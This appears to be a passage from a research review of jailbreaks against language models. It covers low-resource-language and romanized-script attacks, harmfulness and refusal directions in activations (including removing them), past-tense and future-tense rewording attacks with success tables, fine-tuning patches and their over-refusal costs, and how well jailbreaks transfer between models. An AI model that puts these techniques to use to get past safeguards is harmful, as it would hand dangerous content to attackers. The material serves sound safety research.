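Studies from 2026 still find large gaps between languages in small open models. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The low-resource rate ranged from 28.8% for Qwen2.5 7B to 70.3% for Gemma 2 9B. Refusals of harmless requests stayed low, at 9.8% in the low-resource languages, so the models were not simply refusing any text they couldn't process.

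How large the gap looks depends a great deal on what a study counts. Three of the studies tested the same model, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Study | What counts as a failure | High-resource languages | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ifebi and colleagues | Any reply that isn't a refusal | About 8% | Zulu 97%, Scots Gaelic 98%, Yoruba 100% |
| Aziz and colleagues | Any reply that isn't a refusal | 16.5% | 67.5% (average of six) |
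| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* | A reply that a safety classifier labels unsafe | 0% (English only) | 9.3% (average of five) |

The third study, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), tested 75 requests each in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. No more than eight replies in any language were unsafe. The same model therefore failed on every Yoruba request by one measure and on about a tenth by the other.

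The two figures differ partly because the studies used different requests, but their measures also err in opposite directions. Ifebi and colleagues excluded incoherent replies by checking their language, length and characters, but a fluent reply with no content, like those GPT-4 gave in Scots Gaelic, passes all of these checks. A safety classifier may instead miss real harm in a language it handles poorly. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), one such classifier matched human labels on all 50 Korean samples but on only 70% of the Swahili ones. The share of Yoruba requests that get a useful harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B is probably between the two figures, but neither study can narrow that range.

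A change of script can matter as much as a change of language. Llama failed to refuse 15% of requests when Ifebi and colleagues translated them into Hindi, and 99% when they also wrote the Hindi in Latin letters. The model's internal signs of harm, which they measured separately, largely disappeared with romanized text, so the model may hardly have understood it. If so, many of those replies would have been useless to an attacker.

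### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may not have detected the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text.

Aziz and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They averaged the activations for harmful requests in ten high-resource languages (μ_H), did the same for harmless ones (μ_N), and took the difference as a "harmfulness direction":

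v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

A request x with activations h(x) gets the score s(x) = h(x) · v, which is higher the further the activations lie along the direction v toward the harmful side. Removing this direction from the activations while the models were answering tested whether it affects their behaviour. In high-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests fell to almost zero in Qwen and to below 15% in Gemma and Llama.

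They then scored requests in low-resource languages along the same direction. In most of them, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model rarely refused. But harmful requests scored lower on average than in high-resource languages. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5. In English, harmful requests average 8 and harmless ones 2. In Swahili, the averages are 4 and 0. The score still separates the two kinds of request in Swahili, but the model answers the typical harmful one because it scores below 5.

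If a weak signal explains these failures, strengthening it by adding the direction should restore refusals, and in many cases it did. The low-resource languages needed a larger addition than the others. Aziz and colleagues then built a classifier that decides when to add the direction and when to remove it, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language. In low-resource languages, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose to 54.5 percentage points, from about 34 without the classifier. The models still answered some harmful requests after the addition, so a weak signal can't be the whole explanation.

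*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar separation in another multilingual model. In the model's middle layers, the harm directions for English and several Indian languages were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical. The change in activations that accompanies a refusal grew mostly in later layers and was almost perpendicular to the harm directions. Such a model can detect harm equally well in two languages and still refuse less often in one of them.

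The title of Aziz and colleagues' paper goes further than the evidence in ruling out "representation failures". Ifebi and colleagues also found a harm signal too weak to trigger refusals in languages with a moderate amount of text, such as Turkish and Hindi. In Yoruba and Zulu, however, their classifiers did barely better than chance at telling harmful from harmless requests in the late layers. The two groups' results conflict for Yoruba, which both tested on the same Llama and Qwen models. One likely reason is that Ifebi and colleagues made each harmless request by replacing only the harmful phrases in a harmful one. Aziz and colleagues used separate sets of harmful and harmless requests, which a classifier may partly distinguish by topic. They also measured at middle layers, before those where Ifebi and colleagues saw the signal collapse.

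Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, are more pessimistic still. They computed a separate harm direction for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and measured how much of the English one each retained:

retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

In nearly every combination of language and model, the share was under 10%, and in some it was negative. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. These results are hard to reconcile with the high scores that Aziz and colleagues report for Swahili and Amharic, although a direction pooled from ten languages may transfer better than one from English alone. Oppong and colleagues generated no answers, so they did not test whether a low share leads to fewer refusals.

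An earlier paper, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), argued that refusal works through much the same direction in every language, and that low-resource jailbreaks succeed because models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly in those languages. This explanation probably still fits the languages with the least text. In Guarani, Ifebi and colleagues found almost no separation in any of their three models. Strengthening a weak signal of harm or lowering the threshold for refusal could help in languages where the signal exists, but a model that barely distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in Guarani would first have to learn the difference.

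## Past-tense requests

A past-tense request stays in plain English and keeps its topic and most of its words. A chatbot that can read "How do I make soap?" can also read "How did people make soap?", so u in the three-factor formula is close to 1 for both, and any rise in harmful answers must come mainly from fewer refusals. Unlike encoding or translation, changing the tense alters the meaning a little, because someone who asks how people made soap may want a recipe or a historical account.

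### The 2024 experiment

In July 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested past-tense rewordings of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten kinds of harm. They allowed up to 20 automatic rewordings of each request and counted a success if any got an unsafe answer. Three judges scored the answers. GPT-4 rated them from 1 to 10 for how fully they broke safety guidelines and completed the task. Llama-3 70B was instructed to count an answer as a jailbreak only if it gave specific details. The third judge was a simple set of rules. Its figures deserve less trust because it counted 34% of GPT-4o mini's replies to direct requests as jailbreaks, while the other two counted 1%.

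| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (Llama-3 judge) | Future tense (GPT-4 judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
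| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |

Llama-3 8B did best, but it was also the only model that ran with an added instruction encouraging refusals. R2D2 is an open model trained to resist greedy coordinate gradient, the computer search for strings of characters, but that training evidently did little against a change of tense. Strings from such a search worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 1% to GPT-4o, according to the Llama-3 judge. Yet GPT-4o, the newer model, was slightly worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo at resisting past-tense requests.

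Repeated tries explain only part of the result, since a single rewording already worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. If every try had that chance, independently of the others, 20 tries would succeed almost without fail:

1 − (1 − 0.57)^20 ≈ 0.99999995

Twelve of the 100 requests failed in all 20 versions. If every request had the same 57% chance per try, three tries would have been enough to pass 88%. A request with a 14% chance per try would fail all 20 tries only about 5% of the time, so most of those 12 probably had an even lower chance. The 57% is therefore an average over requests that nearly always succeed and a few that hardly ever do. More tries can still help, as the method succeeded on all 50 requests from AdvBench with 100 tries each.

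### Future tense and the requests that failed

Future-tense versions also succeed more often than direct requests on every model, though the gain is usually smaller than for past-tense versions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that models may treat a question about history as more innocent than one about plans. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It is also hard to check how comparable the rewordings were, because the paper's appendix repeats the past-tense instruction in place of the future-tense one.

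The future-tense results also help show how much of the effect comes from the past tense itself. A past-tense rewording usually also turns a command into a general question about what people do, and the future-tense versions presumably did the same. On GPT-4o, the future-tense versions account for 60 points of an 87-point rise, which suggests that much of the effect there has little to do with the past tense. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they account for only 5 points out of 53, so the past tense itself seems to matter a great deal for that model.

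The method worked almost perfectly on most models for hacking, fraud, economic harm and government decisions. It did worse on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think requests in those categories contain more telltale words that trigger a refusal in any tense. They also noticed failures on very specific tasks, such as a poem glorifying a particular event.

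A change of meaning could explain the poem example at least as well. "Write a birthday poem for my aunt" becomes something like "How did people write birthday poems for their aunts?", and a good answer to that describes poems without containing one, so the judge finds no poem when it compares the answer with the original request. Requests for general know-how lose much less of their meaning when reworded, because a description of how people did something can also serve as instructions.

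### Patching one form

Refusal training can cover past-tense requests if developers include them in the training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took half of the 100 requests, paired 394 past-tense versions of them with a one-line refusal, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these pairs. They tested the models on the other half. Every training run used the same 394 refusals, but the number of ordinary conversations mixed in varied. To measure over-refusal, they gave each model 100 harmless requests on topics close to the harmful ones. The conversation counts below are calculated from the percentages.

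| Share of refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense success (GPT-4 judge) | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 61% |

The trade-off between safety and over-refusal looks good for the model trained with 2% refusals, which was slightly safer than Llama-3 8B and refused far fewer harmless requests (6% against 19%). Raising the share from 2% to 5% eliminated the remaining successful jailbreaks, but the model then refused more than one in five borderline requests. The test set had only 50 requests, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of several percent.

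The training also worked on harmful past-tense requests that the model had not seen. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report no test of the patched models on the future tense or any other rewording, so it is unknown whether the training works against those too. A developer who patches a model this way has to know about each form in advance, and each patch makes the model refuse more harmless requests, although more ordinary training data would probably reduce this effect.

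The training may also make models refuse more harmless requests than the table suggests. The harmless requests in the test came from JailbreakBench, apparently without any change of tense. After this training, a model might start refusing a student's question about the history of explosives, and the test did not include such questions.

### Whether a historical question deserves an answer

So far the past tense looks like a plain case of mismatched generalization, because adding examples of the missing form fixed the problem.

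It is also debatable whether the model made a mistake. People ask how others forged paintings or smuggled alcohol because they are curious, and encyclopedias contain the answers. A model that treats such a question more leniently than "tell me how to forge a painting" is responding to a real difference between the requests. On this view, some of the 88% are reasonable answers to reasonable questions, and they count as jailbreaks only because the judge compares them with the original request.

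The measured success rate depends partly on the judge's standard. When the judge required specific details, the rate fell from 88% to 65% for GPT-4o, from 53% to 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 82% to 41% for Phi-3-Mini. Across the eight models, the stricter standard removed between a fifth and two thirds of the successes.

Leniency toward past-tense requests is defensible for general history, but much less so for the level of detail that models gave. Even according to the stricter judge, GPT-4o gave specific harmful content for 65 of 100 requests, and working instructions are equally dangerous in any tense. Many of the reworded requests were also about the recent past, so the answers could still apply today. A set of harmless past-tense questions on the same topics would have helped to show whether the models could distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones.

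### Tenses and languages inside the model

Andriushchenko and Flammarion contrast the past tense with translation. Earlier research had found that refusal training in English carries over to other languages. They conjecture that this happens because a concept has similar internal representations in every language, whereas its representations must differ between tenses.

The part about languages is partly right. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, which covers 14 languages, supports the idea of a shared mechanism. But GPT-4 answered more than half of the AdvBench requests in Zulu, so refusals had not carried over to every language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* (2026) found in controlled experiments that training on English preferences alone was not enough to make models safe in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Training on several languages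 improved safety without lowering general performance.

The part about tenses has a logical gap. A model must represent the difference between English and Swahili somewhere too, or it could not reply in the right language. What matters is whether a difference affects refusal. Suppose, as a simplification, that the activations for a past-tense request are a sum m + t, where m carries the content and t the tense. If refusal depends on a score along some direction v, as in the experiments on harmfulness directions, the score is

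(m + t) · v = m · v + t · v

Suppose the content contributes 8 to the score and the model refuses anything above 5. If t is perpendicular to v, it adds nothing, and the model refuses however large t is. If t contributes −4, the score drops to 4 and the model answers. So distinct representations are not enough to explain the failure. The tense has to push the score in the harmless direction, which seems more like the model has learned to associate history with harmlessness.

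Two of the paper's results also fit poorly with the conjecture. The future tense should need its own representation as much as the past tense does, yet future-tense requests worked less well as a jailbreak. The fine-tuned models, whose new refusal examples were all in the past tense, also began refusing harmless requests that were apparently not in the past tense. Refusals can therefore carry over at least from the past tense to other tenses, although this could simply be a general increase in caution. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not examine activations, so they did not test the conjecture.

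### Reasoning about a written policy

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, the models can reason about the company's safety policies when a prompt looks unsafe, and this made them better at resisting known jailbreaks.

Past-tense requests still worked on o1-mini and o1-preview. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured success rates of 84% on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview with the GPT-4 judge, and 50% on both with the Llama-3 judge. Future-tense requests reached 45% and 56%. Many of the answers were less useful to an attacker than these rates imply. For example, a model might explain in general terms how people write a certain kind of article without writing one, or leave out the details of a recipe. In the successful cases, the summary of the model's reasoning often described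 the request as potentially harmful but historical, and the model then answered it.

OpenAI had also put filters in front of these models. The filters blocked 78% of the direct requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones. An attacker with 20 versions to try can usually succeed even if a quarter of them are blocked, so the filters were not much of an obstacle.

In December 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, the training method behind its o-series models. Developers place the relevant policy text in the prompt, have a model reason about it and answer, and then delete the policy text from the record. Fine-tuning on these records teaches the model to recall the policy without seeing it. Then, during reinforcement learning, a second model, which can read the policy, scores the answers. No person has to write the reasoning or the answers.

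OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o and other models at both refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. In its announcement, OpenAI claims strong generalization to unfamiliar forms of request but does not specify which forms, and it mentions no past-tense test. The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, added that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed against models that do not reason as o1 does, so new ones might work better. The past-tense rewording was not designed against reasoning models either, but it worked on the previews.

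Reasoning probably helps less with past-tense requests than with ciphers. When o1 decodes a ROT13 request, it recovers a plain harmful sentence that the policy clearly covers. A past-tense request has nothing to decode. The model has to judge whether the policy covers a question about history, and the answer may depend on the details. Experiments by Wang and colleagues fit this. Training open models to reason about safety stopped SelfCipher completely. It also helped against past-tense requests, which standard refusal training had handled badly, but did not stop them all.

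### Tests on newer models

The original result on GPT-4o has held up. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 published jailbreaks from the papers and, where available, the code. Their version of the past-tense method had a success rate of 83.9%, compared with the 88% originally reported.

The most direct evidence on newer text models comes from Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*. They wrote 60 requests about harms familiar in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes and homemade firearms, and put each into several time frames in English and Hausa. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers, and human experts agreed with it on 86.7% of a sample. The English success rates, calculated from the shares of safe answers, were as follows:

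| Model | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 83% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73% | 92% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 85% | 43% |

These figures are much higher than the 0% or 1% that older models scored on direct requests in 2024, but the requests were different. Some concerned cheating in exams or tampering with electricity meters, and the models answered many of them even without any disguise. A historical answer is also easier to defend when the request is mild, and Said and Sani found that the most common kind of unsafe answer presented usable information as a history lesson. The results show that tense still affected how leading models behaved in late 2025, but they are weak evidence of how those models would handle the more serious requests in JailbreakBench.

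Rewriting requests in the future tense raised the success rate on every model in 2024 but lowered it here. If models failed only because a form was unfamiliar, questions about what people will do in ten years should also make them fail. The results fit better with the explanation that models treat history as safe and speculation about future harm as suspicious. Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *PAST2HARM*, likewise found the past tense more effective than the future tense on three image generators.

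Translating past-tense requests from English to Hausa had little further effect on GPT-5.1. In the present tense, translation cut its share of safe answers from 62% to 30%. In the past tense, the share was already 17% in English and fell only to 15% in Hausa. Claude Opus 4.5 was somewhat safer in Hausa than in English in all three tenses.

Fang and colleagues also ran their 30 attacks on ten models, including GPT-5.1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, using AdvBench requests. The past-tense method and two other ways of rephrasing a request averaged 39% across the ten, the lowest of any class of attack. Disguising a request as code or a structured document averaged 66%. No published past-tense test seems to cover the leading text models released in 2026, so it is unclear whether they still have the weakness.

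### Whether one jailbreak carries over between models

Andriushchenko and Flammarion call their method universal and transferable because the same instruction produced working rewordings for many requests and for models from several companies. That description is true of the method but less true of any particular prompt.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how far jailbreak prompts carry over from one model to another under the most favourable conditions. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, they took three small models that differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its data. They put each of these 75 models through the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order each time. Each of the resulting 150 models then gave 20 answers to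 each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

Chang and colleagues call a prompt reliable on a model if it avoids a refusal at least nine times in ten. This is how often a prompt that was reliable on one model was also reliable on another:

| What the two models share | Reliable on both |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 75.0% |
| The same data, but separate pretraining runs | 60.9% |
| Neither | 58.7% |

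Sharing data hardly helped unless the models also came from the same run. Rankings of attacks were even less stable. Among pairs of models from different runs on the same data, only 27% had the same best jailbreak template out of 91.

The differences are smaller when strong prompts are considered as a group. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run. A strong prompt therefore usually stays fairly strong, though its exact reliability and rank change. The models had just one billion parameters, and the judge checked only for refusals and missed many of them, so the percentages may not apply to commercial systems. Commercial models can differ far more. Fang and colleagues found one attack that succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1 and on none to gpt-oss-120b.

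This matters more to someone testing a model against past-tense requests than to someone attacking with them. An attacker who generates 20 new versions of a request needs only one to work on the target model. A developer who retrains a model and tests it on last year's successful prompts may see most of them fail, but that doesn't show that new rewordings would fail too.
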